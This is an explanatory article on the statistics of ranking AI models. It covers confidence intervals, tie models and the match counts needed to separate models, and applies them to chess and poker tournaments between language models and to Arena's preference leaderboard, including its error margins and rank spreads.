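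The "sandwich" method needs only one fit. It replaces the theoretical variance p(1−p) with the squared difference between each result and its prediction. The method is named for its formula, which puts this measured variation between two copies of another matrix.

The choice of method matters when matches can end in ties. If two equal models tie in 20% of their matches and each tie counts as half a win, the variance per match is 0.20 instead of 0.25. After 10,000 matches, the simple formula would give a margin of 6.8 points, while the bootstrap and the sandwich method would both give about 6.1. Neither of these two methods corrects for votes that aren't independent, such as many votes by one person, unless the analyst groups those votes together.

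In its 2024 paper on Chatbot Arena, LMSYS compared bootstrap and sandwich intervals on 213,576 votes and found them nearly identical. The sandwich intervals were wider but more stable in small samples, and slightly narrower in large ones, so LMSYS adopted them. In simulations, the intervals contained the true ratings about as often as they should, regardless of the number of models. LMArena, the company that grew out of the project, later published its ranking code, which also uses a direct formula instead of the bootstrap. This and other changes made the calculation more than 30 times as fast.

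### Errors that ratings share

A model's rating depends on its opponents' ratings, which are also estimates, and the error in them makes its rating less certain. When the models are nearly equal in strength, this uncertainty can be calculated by treating them as points in an electrical circuit, where a pair that has played n matches is joined by a wire with resistance 1/n. Resistances add up along a chain of opponents, and every extra route between two models lowers the total resistance between them. The standard error of the gap between their ratings is 347 times the square root of that total.

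Suppose A and B play each other 1,000 times, but each plays a reference model, C, only 100 times. If the arena fixes C's rating at 1,000, the standard errors of A's and B's ratings are both 25 points. The standard error of the gap between A and B is 11 points, not the 36 one would get by treating those errors as independent. With so few matches against C, A's and B's ratings may both be too high or too low, but mostly by the same amount, so most of that error cancels in the gap.

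The margin around a single rating therefore depends on the reference. If the arena fixed A at 1,000 instead, A would have no error and C would have an error of 25 points. Ameli, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) prove in *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* that match results can determine only differences between ratings. They call estimating the uncertainty of a single rating "intrinsically ill-posed".

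The uncertainty in a ranking depends on which models play each other as well as on the number of matches. For example, 20 models of similar strength might play 19,000 matches in total. If every pair plays 100 matches, the rating gap between any two models has a standard error of 11 points. If each model plays only its neighbors in the ranking, 1,000 times each, the standard error is still 11 points for neighbors but 48 points for the first and last models. The gap between those two is the sum of 19 gaps between neighbors, each estimated with its own error.

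When few matches link two groups of models, every comparison between the groups is imprecise. If only 100 matches link older models to newer ones, the standard error of the gap between an old model and a new one is at least 35 points, no matter how often the models play within their own groups. Real arenas schedule matches very unevenly. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) found large disparities in the amount of arena data available to proprietary and open-source developers, and reports that the arena retired many models without telling their developers.

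An uneven schedule can also change what the ratings estimate. If the Bradley-Terry model were exactly right, the choice of opponents would affect only the margins of error. But an AI model may do unusually well against one opponent, and the fitted ratings then depend on how often the two have met. To make all pairs count equally, LMSYS weighted each vote by one divided by the probability of drawing that pair.

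The weights make the ratings less precise. Suppose a model has played 900 matches against one opponent and 100 against another, all between equally strong models. To give the two opponents equal weight, each of the 100 matches has to count nine times as much as each of the 900. The 1,000 matches then provide only as much information as 360 equally weighted ones, and the standard error rises from 11 to 18 points.

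### Ties and covariance

Counting a tie as half a win is simple, but it doesn't predict how often ties occur. Ameli and colleagues analyzed 1,374,996 votes on 129 models, and 20.4% of the votes were ties. Voters had compared only 3,455 of the 8,256 possible pairs of models.

An older extension of the Bradley-Terry model, by Rao and Kupper, accounts for ties by adding a threshold of t points. A model with a lead of d points wins with probability 1 / (1 + 10^(−(d−t)/400)), as if it were rated t points lower. Its opponent's chance of winning is reduced in the same way, and the remaining probability goes to a tie. If equal models tie 20% of the time, t is 70 points. At a lead of 200 points, the formula then predicts 68% wins, 17% losses and 15% ties.

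On the arena's votes, this model and a similar one by Davidson were off by more than 10% in predicting ties. Ameli and colleagues let the threshold vary with the two AI models being compared, without fitting a separate threshold for every pair. This reduced the error by a factor of about a hundred and also improved the predictions of wins and losses.

They also added covariance between the models' performances, not between the errors in their ratings. A model performs better on some prompts than on others, and two models may do well on the same ones. The difference between their performances then varies less, so the same average gap makes the winner more predictable. In this version, the chance of winning depends on the average gap divided by the standard deviation of the difference, which can vary from pair to pair.

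Ameli and colleagues compared rankings from 12 of their 30 statistical models in detail. The top places were stable, while lower places moved more. Across all 30, whether a model included covariance affected the order more than how it handled ties, so predicting ties better doesn't necessarily change the ranking much. An arena's margins of error cover only chance variation in the votes. They leave out the uncertainty from the choice of statistical model, which mostly affects the lower places.

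### From ratings to an order

A full ranking is correct only if every neighboring pair is in the right order. With 20 models spaced 10 points apart, there are 19 such pairs. If each pair plays 1,000 matches of its own, the better model of a pair comes out ahead 82% of the time, but all 19 pairs are in the right order only about 2% of the time. For a 95% chance of a completely correct order, each pair needs about 9,350 matches, or 178,000 in all.

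Showing that the order is correct takes more matches. If all 20 models were equal and a tester checked the 19 adjacent pairs separately at the 5% level, there would be a 62% chance of at least one false difference. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, so each pair must pass at the 0.26% level, which requires an observed gap of 3.01 standard errors instead of 1.96. For 80% power, this multiplies the matches needed per pair by (3.01 + 0.84)² / (1.96 + 0.84)², or about 1.9. A 10-point lead then requires about 17,900 decisive matches per pair instead of 9,480.

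Even then, each pair has a one in five chance of remaining undecided. An 80% chance of confirming all 19 differences requires about 33,600 matches per pair, or about 640,000 in total.

The correction grows slowly with the number of comparisons. Testing all 190 pairs instead of the 19 neighboring ones raises the multiplier only from 1.9 to 2.6. The small gaps between neighbors increase the number of matches needed much more than the number of tests does.

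The top-rated model in a large group is also likely to be overrated. Suppose 20 models are equally strong and their ratings have independent standard errors of 11 points. On average, the highest rating will be about 21 points too high and the lowest about 21 points too low, so the ratings will span about 41 points by chance alone.

LMSYS dealt with multiple comparisons by widening the intervals until there was a 95% chance that every one contained its model's true rating. A model then ranks below another only if its whole interval lies below the other's, a rule Arena still uses for its published rank ranges. This rule is stricter than testing the gap between two ratings directly. Two independent ratings with ordinary margins of ±21.5 points need a gap of 43 points before their intervals separate, but the 95% margin for the gap is about 30 points. That margin is smaller if the two ratings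 share much of their error.

### What is provable about full and partial rankings

Many readers want to know only which models belong in the top five or ten. Chen and Suh (2015), in *Spectral MLE*, studied how many matches this takes when chance decides which pairs meet and the Bradley-Terry model holds. The number is proportional to

n × ln(n) / gap²

where n is the number of models and the gap separates the last model inside the top group from the first one outside it. The gap has the same effect as for a single pair, and doubling the number of models slightly more than doubles the number of matches. The order inside the group makes no difference. If the fifth model is well ahead of the sixth, an arena can identify the top five long before it can say which of them is best.

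Chen and Suh also prove that no method of analysis can beat this formula by more than a constant factor. The schedule must connect all the models. If pairings are random, each model must therefore meet about ln(n) others on average, or about six in a field of 427.

Getting the full order right requires telling each model apart from its neighbors, which takes more matches when the gaps between them are smaller. Adding models to the same range of strength creates more gaps and makes them smaller, so the total number of matches needed rises with n³ × ln(n), where n is the number of models. In the earlier example, 20 models spread over 190 points needed 178,000 matches for a 95% chance of the right order. Forty models over the same range would need about 1.8 million, ten times as many.

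Shah and Wainwright (2015), in *Simple, Robust and Optimal Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons*, prove a similar result without assuming the Bradley-Terry model. They rank each model by its average chance of beating a randomly chosen entrant, which is defined even when A usually beats B, B usually beats C, and C usually beats A. Counting wins recovers the top group or the full order, again within a constant factor of the smallest possible number of matches. Their proof assumes that every pair is equally likely to meet. In an arena that matches strong models mostly with other strong ones, a plain count of wins would underrate them.

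These constant factors are too large for planning a real tournament. With 20 models 10 points apart, Shah and Wainwright's theorem guarantees the correct top five after roughly ten million matches, but it rules out a reliable ranking method only when there are fewer than about 3,000. The theorems show how the number of matches needed grows as more models are included and their ratings get closer, but the actual number has to be calculated or simulated for each set of models.

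### Spending matches on close pairs

An adaptive schedule, which uses early results to decide which models meet next, can greatly reduce the number of matches needed. Suppose 20 models form a ranking with 18 gaps of 50 points and one of 10. Separating two neighboring models takes about 370 matches when the gap is 50 points and 9,350 when it is 10. If every neighboring pair plays 9,350 matches, the total is about 178,000. An organizer who stops matching pairs once they are clearly separated needs only about 16,000, plus some matches to discover which pair is close.

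If all 19 gaps are 10 points, adaptive sampling saves no matches, because every pair needs the same number. Chen and Suh reach the same conclusion by comparing their formula with the best bound then known for adaptive methods. Adaptive sampling helps most when a few pairs are much closer than the rest.

LMSYS chose each pair of models with probability proportional to how much one more vote would narrow the confidence interval for the pair's win rate. This favors evenly matched pairs, because their results vary more, and pairs with few votes. If two pairs' results vary equally, a pair with 100 votes is about eight times as likely to be chosen as one with 400. Every pair must keep some chance of being chosen for the usual confidence intervals to remain valid.

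The researchers tested the adaptive rule on votes simulated from ratings they had fitted to the real votes. Estimating the win rates of all pairs to a chosen precision took 6,800 votes with random pairing and 4,400 with the adaptive rule, or 35% fewer. Estimating the ratings themselves to a precision of about 52 points took 17,200 votes with random pairing and 16,400 with the adaptive rule, only 5% fewer.

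The saving in votes is probably smaller for ratings, because a model's rating already uses all of its matches, as well as its opponents' matches with one another. A few more votes for a rarely matched pair improve that pair's estimated win rate much more than they improve either model's rating. The rule is also designed to make win rates precise, not to get the order right, so it still assigns some votes to pairs whose order is already clear.

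## Chess and poker tournaments between AI models

In August 2025, Google held both a chess knockout and an all-play-all league for the same eight models, so the two formats can be compared on real results. Poker followed in 2026. It takes far more play in poker than in chess to tell which of two models is better.

### Twelve wins out of twelve

The entrants were general-purpose language models, not chess programs, and several had trouble following the rules. A model lost the game if it failed four times in a row to name a legal move (Pinhata, 2025, *Grok 4 Dominates AI Chess Tournament Day 1*). Each series had four games, plus a tie-break if the score was level.

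| Round | Winner | Loser | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quarterfinal | o3 | Kimi k2 | 4–0 |
| Quarterfinal | o4-mini | DeepSeek R1 | 4–0 |
| Quarterfinal | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude 4 Opus | 4–0 |
| Quarterfinal | Grok 4 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 4–0 |
| Semifinal | o3 | o4-mini | 4–0 |
| Semifinal | Grok 4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3–2 |
| Third place | Gemini 2.5 Pro | o4-mini | 3.5–0.5 |
| Final | o3 | Grok 4 | 4–0 |

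The only close series was the semifinal between Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. According to Chessdom's *Grok vs o3 Open AI is the final of Kaggle Arena*, it was tied 2–2 after four games, and Grok 4 reached the final by winning a single Armageddon game, in which a draw counts as a win for Black. If the first four games all had winners, the exact 95% interval based on them for Grok 4's chance of beating Gemini in a single game runs from 7% to 93%.

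The BBC's *OpenAI beats Elon Musk's Grok in AI chess tournament* quotes Pinhata as saying that Grok 4 had looked unstoppable before the semifinals. That impression was based on four games against Gemini 2.5 Flash. In the final, Grok 4 repeatedly lost its queen. A language model doesn't tire, so the more likely explanations are luck and a stronger opponent.

o3 won all 12 of its games, as Chessdom's *o3 OpenAI wins Kaggle Game Arena AI Exhibition Chess* reports. Suppose that all eight models were equal, no game was drawn and the results were independent. A given model would then win 12 games out of 12 in one tournament in 4,096. Any of the eight could have done it, so some model would finish with a perfect score in one tournament in 512. On these assumptions, luck is a poor explanation for o3's record. If o3 had the same chance in every game, the exact 95% interval for that chance starts at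 74%, which corresponds to a lead of about 177 rating points.

This evidence covers only the three models that o3 played. Gemini 2.5 Pro was not among them, so in this bracket it can be compared with o3 only through their results against Grok 4 and o4-mini.

The calculation also depends heavily on the games being independent. Kimi k2 lost all four of its games by failing to find a legal move, and none lasted more than eight moves, so the four losses reveal the same weakness. Models may also keep playing the same opening. *Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) reports that in a later league, the models unanimously favored the Sicilian Defense when they could choose freely.

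If the four games of a series always had the same result, o3's 12–0 record would mean only that it had won three series, as the champion of every eight-model bracket does. Partial repetition also makes a 12–0 record more likely. If the models are equal and all games are independent, some model finishes 12–0 in 0.2% of tournaments. That figure rises to 1% if the four games are copies of one another in one series in ten, and to 18% if they are copies in half of all series.

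### What the league adds

The league put the two finalists in the same order as the knock-out, with o3 291 points ahead of Grok 4 by Chessdom's figures. If that gap is accurate, o3 would sweep a four-game series against Grok 4 about half the time, ignoring draws. If o3 had the same lead over every opponent, and one extra game settled any 2–2 score, it would win 97% of its series and 91% of knock-out tournaments. The large gap therefore gave the knock-out a good chance of producing the right champion.

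The two results aren't fully independent, though. Google described the exhibition games as a sample from the matches, so some or all of o3's 12 games may also count in the league. They would make up at most 12 of its 280 league games, 40 against each of seven opponents.

The league had 40 or more games per pair instead of the hundred-plus first announced. Between two equal models, 40 games without draws give a 95% margin of 15 percentage points on the win share, or about 108 rating points. A hundred games reduce that to 68 points. The league's margins are smaller because its ratings also use the two models' results against everyone else. With eight equal models, the margin on the gap between any two is 54 points at 40 games per pair and 34 points at 100. Draws make these margins smaller and lopsided pairings make them larger, but o3's lead over Grok 4 is several times as large as any plausible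 margin, so the missing games matter only for closer pairs.

Two closely rated models led the chess league that Google published in February 2026. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues had every model play 40 games against each of the others, 20 with each color. Gemini 3 Pro Preview finished on 1325 points and Gemini 3 Flash Preview on 1297. Confirming a 28-point lead with 80% power takes about 1,200 decisive games. Games against other opponents help little, because the third-placed model, o3, was almost 300 points further back. The order of the top two is therefore close to a guess, but both are clearly ahead of o3.

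The researchers ran a second league to test whether the results depended on a favorite opening. Every game started from one of 20 popular two-move openings. The overall ranking was similar, which makes it less likely that the first ranking reflected only how well the models play a single opening, such as the Sicilian.

### Fewer games for lopsided pairs

Google has since stopped giving every pair of models the same number of games. *Schedule, Rank, Profile* (Plomecka, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes a scheduler that regularly refits the ratings for each type of game and calculates the confidence in each pair's order. A pair keeps its full target number of games up to 95% confidence. The target falls to 78% of the original at 98% confidence and to 49% at 99%. It rises again if new results reduce the confidence.

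In chess, 711 pairs of models played 8,838 matches, an average of 12 per pair. Playing the full 40 per pair would have required 28,440. Across ten games, pairs within 40 rating points of each other played 96% of their allowed matches, while pairs at least 500 points apart played 16%.

Plomecka and colleagues checked the method on an earlier chess league in which 18 models had played all 6,120 games. The scheduler needed 1,462 of them and ordered 1.1% of the pairs differently from the full league. Spreading the same number of games evenly over all pairs left 2.1% ordered differently. Because even the full league only estimates the true order, the researchers also simulated models of known strength. With 40 models, the scheduler got 2.3% of pairs wrong after 7,820 games, and the full league got 1.4% wrong after 31,200, about four times as many.

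It can't give a close pair more games than the pair's allowance. The games it saves on lopsided pairs reduce the total number played instead of going to the close pairs that need them. Plomecka and colleagues call the allowances operational settings, not sample sizes derived from statistics. Forty chess games are far too few for a pair as close as the two Gemini models.

### Why poker takes so many hands

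Most AI poker matches use no-limit Texas hold'em, in which players receive two private cards, share up to five more and may bet all their chips. The usual measure of success is big blinds won per 100 hands, where a big blind is the larger of the two forced bets that start each hand. *GTO Wizard Benchmark* (Provost, Ilenic and colleagues, 2026) reports that strong professionals win about 5 big blinds per 100 hands.

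Luck has a large effect on poker results. In a 2015 match of 80,000 hands, four professionals beat the poker program Claudico by just over 9 big blinds per 100 hands. *AIVAT* (Burch, Schmid and colleagues, 2018) describes the result as only on the edge of statistical significance. If that margin was about 1.96 standard errors, the standard error was about 4.6 big blinds per 100 hands. The match had 800 blocks of 100 hands, so the standard deviation of a single block was about 4.6 × √800, or 130 big blinds.

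With that figure, the number of hands needed to show that one player is better than another, at 5% significance and 80% power, is

hands = 100 × (2.8 × 130 / edge)²

where the edge is in big blinds per 100 hands and 2.8 is the sum of 1.96 and 0.84. The last column assumes a method that cuts the number of hands to a tenth.

| Edge per 100 hands | Hands needed | Hands with a tenfold saving |
|---|---|---|
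| 50 | 5,300 | 530 |
| 20 | 33,000 | 3,300 |
| 10 | 130,000 | 13,000 |
| 5 | 530,000 | 53,000 |

Confirming a 100-point rating lead in chess takes about a hundred decisive games. Confirming a professional-sized edge in poker takes half a million hands, because the average gain per hand is 0.05 big blinds and the standard deviation is 13 big blinds.

PokerBattle, a 2025 online contest between nine language models, fell far short of this. The models played 3,799 hands over five days, according to tbreak's *OpenAI o3 wins AI poker tournament*. TechRadar's *OpenAI beats Google, Meta, and Grok in all-AI poker tournament* reports that, with a big blind of $20, o3 won $36,691 in play money and Claude Sonnet 4.5 won $33,641. The $3,050 difference is about 4 big blinds per 100 hands.

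If winnings have a standard deviation of 130 big blinds per 100 hands, one model's total after 3,799 hands has a standard deviation of about $16,000, and the gap between two models has a standard deviation of about $22,700. Two equally good models would then finish at least $3,050 apart 89% of the time. The 130 figure comes from two-player poker, and players at a full table fold more often, so the true swings were probably smaller. At half that figure, equally good models would still finish at least that far apart 79% of the time. At the full 130, each model would need to play about 1.6 million hands to confirm a $3,050 gap over 3,799 hands.

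o3's profit is less impressive than it looks for another reason. If all nine models had been equal, the luckiest would have finished roughly $25,000 ahead on average, using the same standard deviation.

### Playing the same cards twice

Organizers can remove part of the luck by dealing the same cards twice. In duplicate poker, two models play a sequence of hands, then swap seats and cards and replay the hands. Suppose model A holds two aces and wins 40 big blinds from B. In the replay, B holds the aces and wins 30 from A. A's net gain is 10 big blinds, and the advantage of holding aces cancels out.

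The luck of the cards does not cancel completely. If A bets all its chips before the last card and B only checks in the same position, that card decides a large pot in one hand and a small one in the other. In Google's version, the models also see the history of up to 99 earlier hands, including both players' private cards, and can adapt to each other. The two histories soon diverge, so the models may play the same cards differently the second time. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues therefore calculate their margins of error by resampling whole 100-hand episodes, not single hands.

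Vals AI's *Poker Agent* (2025) applied a similar idea to tables of ten models, which played ten fixed sets of deals in ten seating orders, for 10,000 hands in all. A model that finished first in one seating went out early in another. In one replayed deal, different models held the same pair of aces, and their results ranged from a loss of 72 chips to a gain of 467.

Google used duplicate deals for the poker league it released in February 2026. Each of the ten models played 10,000 deals twice against every other model, or 20,000 hands per opponent. This came to 180,000 hands per model and 900,000 in total.

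| Place | Model | Big blinds won per 100 hands |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | GPT-5.2 | +46.6 |
| 2 | o3 | +29.7 |
| 3 | Grok 4 | +27.1 |
| 4 | Claude Opus 4.5 | +17.6 |
| 5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | +12.8 |
| 6 | Gemini 3 Flash | +5.5 |
| 7 | DeepSeek V3.2 | −10.1 |
| 8 | Gemini 3 Pro | −15.2 |
| 9 | Grok 4.1 Fast | −19.2 |
| 10 | GPT-5 mini | −94.9 |

Even without duplicate deals, the 95% margin on each result after 180,000 hands would be about 6 big blinds per 100 hands. GPT-5.2's first place is therefore secure, and its interval overlaps no other model's. o3's lead of 2.6 over Grok 4 is too small to establish that it ranks second. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues also found overlapping intervals between the two Claude models and among the three models above GPT-5 mini.

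In *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena*, Kelly (2026) announced a knock-out tournament alongside the league. The top eight models on the leaderboard were to play the same two-player form of poker from 2 to 4 February, and the full leaderboard was to follow the final. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues describe such tournaments as a means of public communication and base their analysis on the league alone.

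A short bracket would add little to the league results, even if GPT-5.2 won it. In the league, GPT-5.2 won between 57% and 76% of its matches against each opponent. If each round of a bracket were a single match with odds in that range, GPT-5.2 would have a 19% to 44% chance of winning three rounds in a row, so a different champion would be no reason to doubt the league results.

### Subtracting the luck

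Burch and colleagues developed AIVAT, a method that estimates how much luck each event in a hand involved and subtracts it from the result. It uses a value function, a formula or program that estimates how much a player can expect to win from a given position. Suppose that, just before the last shared card, the model's expected winnings average 10 big blinds over all the cards that could come. If the actual card raises the estimate to 40, AIVAT treats the difference of 30 big blinds as luck and subtracts it from the model's result for that hand.

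The value function doesn't have to be accurate. Because the probability of each card is known, the corrections average to zero over all possible cards, whatever values the function assigns. A poor function removes less luck but favors neither player, and a model can't raise its expected score by adapting its play to the method.

Luck also comes from the players' own choices, because good poker players vary their actions at random, for example by bluffing with a weak hand only some of the time. If the evaluator knows a player's strategy, meaning the probability of each action in each position, AIVAT can treat that player's choices like cards and correct for them too. It also averages over all the private cards the player could have held, giving more weight to hands the player would have been more likely to play the same way.

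In one match between professionals and a program, AIVAT cut the standard deviation by 85%. The number of hands needed grows with the square of the standard deviation, so this cut it by a factor of 44. The program DeepStack played professionals in 2016, and with AIVAT its results against individual players were statistically significant after a few hours of play each. Another program, Libratus, played four professionals in 2017 with simpler corrections, and it took almost three weeks of full-day play to get a significant result against the four combined.

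AIVAT's full reduction in variance requires knowing at least one player's strategy. When two language models play each other, nobody knows either model's full action probabilities, so AIVAT can correct only for the luck of the cards. Duplicate deals don't require knowing either player's strategy. The GTO Wizard benchmark avoids the problem by having every model play GTO Wizard's own poker program, whose strategy the company can read.

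### The GTO Wizard benchmark

In the benchmark Provost and colleagues published in March 2026, each model played 5,000 hands. AIVAT reduced the standard deviation to about a third, so those hands measured results about as precisely as 50,000 ordinary ones would. The table gives the leading models' results in big blinds per 100 hands.

| Model | Raw result | Adjusted for luck | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
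| GPT-5.3, extra-high reasoning | −26.3 | −16.0 | 3.0 |
| GPT-5.4, extra-high reasoning | +29.1 | −17.8 | 3.7 |
| GPT-5.3, high reasoning | −22.2 | −18.2 | 3.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +20.9 | −20.4 | 4.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −12.5 | −22.3 | 5.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −30.4 | −30.8 | 2.3 |

After the adjustment, every model lost to a program that plays better than any human, though GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 would have appeared to beat it on raw chip totals. The adjustment also moved GPT-5.3 with extra-high reasoning from sixth place to first.

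The adjusted scores still don't show which model is best. Provost and colleagues give the top two as −16 ± 3 and −17.8 ± 3.7, where the ± is one standard error. The 95% intervals are about twice as wide and overlap, running from −22 to −10 and from −25 to −11. The ±8.6 given for Claude Opus 4.6 in the same summary is about two standard errors, so the margins can't be compared directly from row to row.

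The gap between the top two models is 1.8, with a standard error of 4.8. The highest-ranked model significantly behind first place is Gemini 3.1 Pro, in sixth. To confirm a true gap of 1.8 with 80% power, each of the top two would have to play about 280,000 hands, even with AIVAT. The original 5,000 hands cost $1,041 for GPT-5.3 and $1,915 for GPT-5.4, so the longer test would cost about $165,000 for both models.

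The Annual Computer Poker Competition (ACPC) matched specialized poker programs against each other until 2018. Its 2014 two-player no-limit event had two rankings, and the organizers declared ties in both between programs that were not separated by a significant margin. Nyx, Prelude and Slumbot tied in the ranking by total winnings, and Prelude, Hyperborean and Slumbot tied in the other.

### Different opponents, different orders

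That second ranking, called instant runoff, removes the program with the lowest winnings, recalculates the totals without its matches, and repeats until one program is left. It rewards programs that do well against strong opponents, while total winnings also reward those that win the most from weak ones.

The same distinction affects Google's poker league, which ranks models by total winnings. GPT-5 mini's losses added an average of 10.5 big blinds per 100 hands to each of the other nine models' results, more than the gap between Grok 4 in third place and Claude Opus 4.5 in fourth. Grok 4 won 90% of its matches against GPT-5 mini but had a winning record against only three of its nine opponents. Without GPT-5 mini, Grok 4 might well have finished lower.

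Grok 4 lost 60 big blinds per 100 hands against GTO Wizard's program, about as many as a player who always folds. Gemini 3 Pro lost only 30, although it had finished 42 behind Grok 4 in Google's league. Both differences are too large to be luck. The GTO Wizard test differed from the league in several ways, including deeper stacks and no history of earlier hands, but the change of opponent is a likely cause of the reversal. Grok 4's aggressive style can win large amounts from weak players and lose them to a nearly perfect one. Playing more hands would make each ranking more certain, but the two rankings would still disagree.

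## What the vote counts and error margins of preference arenas show

At the end of November 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon led Arena's text leaderboard by 7 points, but it had about a seventh as many votes as the second-place model. The table gives the top ten for 23–29 November, as IT之家 listed them. The last column shows the 95% margin from the standard-error formula for each model's vote count, assuming evenly matched opponents and no ties.

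| Place | Model | Score | Votes | Margin by formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gemini 4 Carbon | 1527 ± 10 | 4,255 | ±10.4 |
| 2 | Gemini 4 Argon | 1520 ± 5 | 28,856 | ±4.0 |
| 3 | Gemini 4 Neon | 1512 ± 8 | 5,611 | ±9.1 |
| 4 | Muse Wonder | 1512 ± 6 | 17,102 | ±5.2 |
| 5 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 1507 ± 6 | 18,959 | ±4.9 |
| 6 | Claude Fable 5 | 1504 ± 4 | 45,277 | ±3.2 |
| 7 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 1503 ± 3 | 84,109 | ±2.3 |
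| 8 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 1502 ± 8 | 5,842 | ±8.9 |
| 9 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 1502 ± 5 | 22,920 | ±4.5 |
| 10 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 1501 ± 4 | 64,030 | ±2.7 |

### How likely the leader is to be the better model

The standard error is the 95% margin divided by 1.96, which is 5.1 points for Carbon and 2.6 for Argon. If the two errors are independent, the standard error of the gap is √(5.1² + 2.6²), or 5.7 points. The 95% interval for Carbon's lead therefore runs from −4 to 18 points.

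Carbon's observed lead is 1.23 standard errors. If each model was equally likely beforehand to be the better one, and gaps of any size were equally plausible, there is an 89% probability that Carbon is truly ahead. The second assumption favors Carbon, because leading models tend to be close in strength. If true gaps between such models have a standard deviation of 5 points, the probability falls to 79%.

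In early September the top scores were closer. IT之家 then listed Claude Fable 5 at 1507 ± 5 on 27,189 votes and Claude Opus 4.6 at 1505 ± 4 on 72,099. The same calculation gives Fable 5 a 73% chance of being better than Opus 4.6, but only about a 50% chance of being the best of the top ten, mainly because the newly added Fable 5.1, third at 1504 ± 11, could easily have been stronger than either.

Even if the ranking were correct, it would make little difference to most users. The first-place model would beat the tenth-place model in about 54% of votes in the November table and 52% in the September one, counting each tie as half a win.

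Waiting may not settle whether Carbon is better than Argon. Carbon's vote count fell from 4,273 in the full table that Arena published in mid-November to 4,262 a week later and 4,255 a week after that. It had evidently stopped receiving votes, and Arena had presumably discarded a few old ones. Argon gained about 8,000 votes over the same two weeks, but more votes for Argon can't reduce the error in Carbon's score. If the scores stayed the same, Carbon would need roughly 18,000 votes for its lead to be statistically significant.

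### Why the margins differ from the formula

For models with few votes, the published margins are close to the formula's or slightly narrower. Ties explain most of the narrowing because they make results less variable. Carbon had 4,273 votes in mid-November, but 3,309 in the version of the ranking that Arena publishes without ties, so ties made up 23% of its votes. Allowing for them lowers the formula's margin from 10.4 to 9.2 points, compared with a published margin of 10. Without ties, the formula gives 11.8 points and the published margin is 13. Both published margins are about 10% wider than the formula's.

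For models with many votes, the published margins are wider than the formula's. In September the formula gave 4.1 points for Fable 5 and 2.5 for Opus 4.6, but Arena published margins of 5 and 4. With 23% ties, the formula would give 3.6 and 2.2. An additional independent error with a margin of about 3.3 points would account for both differences, since the squares of independent margins add: √(3.6² + 3.3²) is 4.9 and √(2.2² + 3.3²) is 4.0.

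This additional error doesn't shrink as a model collects more votes of its own. It most likely comes from errors in the opponents' ratings, since the ratings of recent models as a group may be slightly too high or too low relative to those of older ones. Lopsided matches and unequal weights probably add to it. The effect can be large. Meta's Llama 3 70B has a margin of 4 points on 156,876 votes, more than twice the 1.7 points that the formula gives.

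Arena also estimates some corrections along with the ratings. Since May, the ranking has included votes from ordinary one-model chats that the site converts into battles, according to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026). In these battles, voters favored the answer on the left, and models had an advantage if they came from the same company as the model that wrote the earlier answers in the chat. Arena added a term to the Bradley-Terry fit to correct for each bias. The terms apply to all models, so many votes help to estimate them, and they probably widen the error margins only slightly.

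Any error that two models' scores share cancels out in the gap between them. If Fable 5 and Opus 4.6 shared all of the additional error in September, the probability that Fable 5 was better rises from 73% to about 80%. The change is much smaller for Carbon and Argon, because most of the uncertainty comes from Carbon's small number of votes.

### How much of the spread in scores is luck

The chance share differs greatly between the whole leaderboard and the top ten. It is the variance of luck (the average squared standard error of the scores) divided by the observed variance. The whole-leaderboard figures use Arena's mid-November table of 421 models.

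| | Whole list | Top ten, late November | Top ten, early September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of scores | 121 | 8.8 | 5.5 |
| Observed variance | 14,570 | 77 | 30 |
| Variance of luck | 12.7 | 10.2 | 11.3 |
| Chance share | 0.09% | 13% | 38% |

The variance due to luck is nearly the same in all three columns, but the spread of the scores differs. The full list runs from 1526 down to 953 and includes small models from 2023, which the leader would beat in about 96% of votes. The newest models are obviously better than those, even without arena votes. In late November, the top ten covered only 26 points, so an error of a few points mattered much more.

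Most of the real spread in the November top ten comes from Carbon and Argon. Without them, the chance share rises to 43% for the other eight. These top-ten figures are approximate because the method assumes the models were chosen without looking at the results. Choosing the highest scores favors lucky models and leaves out some unlucky ones.

Individual ranks remain uncertain even though chance accounts for only a tiny share of the variation across the whole list. In the mid-November table, neighboring models were 1.4 points apart on average. An Anthropic model in 149th place had 153,897 votes and an error margin of only 2 points, but Arena listed its possible rank as anywhere from 130th to 158th.

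### The rank-spread rule

Arena calls this range the rank spread. Arena calculates its two ends from the models' 95% intervals:

best rank = 1 + number of models whose entire interval is above this model's interval

worst rank = 1 + number of other models whose upper limit is above this model's lower limit

A model's best rank is its position if its true score is at the top of its interval and every other model's is at the bottom. Its worst rank is its position in the opposite case.

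In the late-November table, Carbon's interval runs from 1517 to 1537. No other interval lies entirely above it, so Carbon's best rank is first. Its worst rank is fourth, because Argon, Neon and Muse Wonder have upper limits of 1525, 1520 and 1518, all above 1517. Those three models could also be first by this rule. Claude Opus 5.5 could not, because its upper limit of 1513 is below the lower limits of both Carbon and Argon.

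All 421 models in the mid-November table had a rank spread of at least two places. The leader's spread ran from first to third, and the last model's covered the bottom two places. Among models ranked between 50th and 190th, spreads of 20 to 40 places were common.

The rank spread depends heavily on the number of votes. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, in 24th place with 3,995 votes, could have been anywhere from ninth to 50th. Rankings in small categories are even less certain. In one that Arena published in December 2025, a Baidu model was first with a score of 1503 ± 47, based on 179 votes, and its rank spread was 1 to 38.

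Arena describes two models as tied if their rank spreads overlap, which can happen even when their score intervals do not. In mid-November, Carbon's spread was 1 to 3 and Claude Opus 5.5's was 3 to 10, so both could be third. But Carbon's score interval began at 1516, and Opus 5.5's ended at 1513. Both models could be third only because each was hard to distinguish from Muse Wonder, which lay between them.

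### What overlapping intervals can and cannot establish

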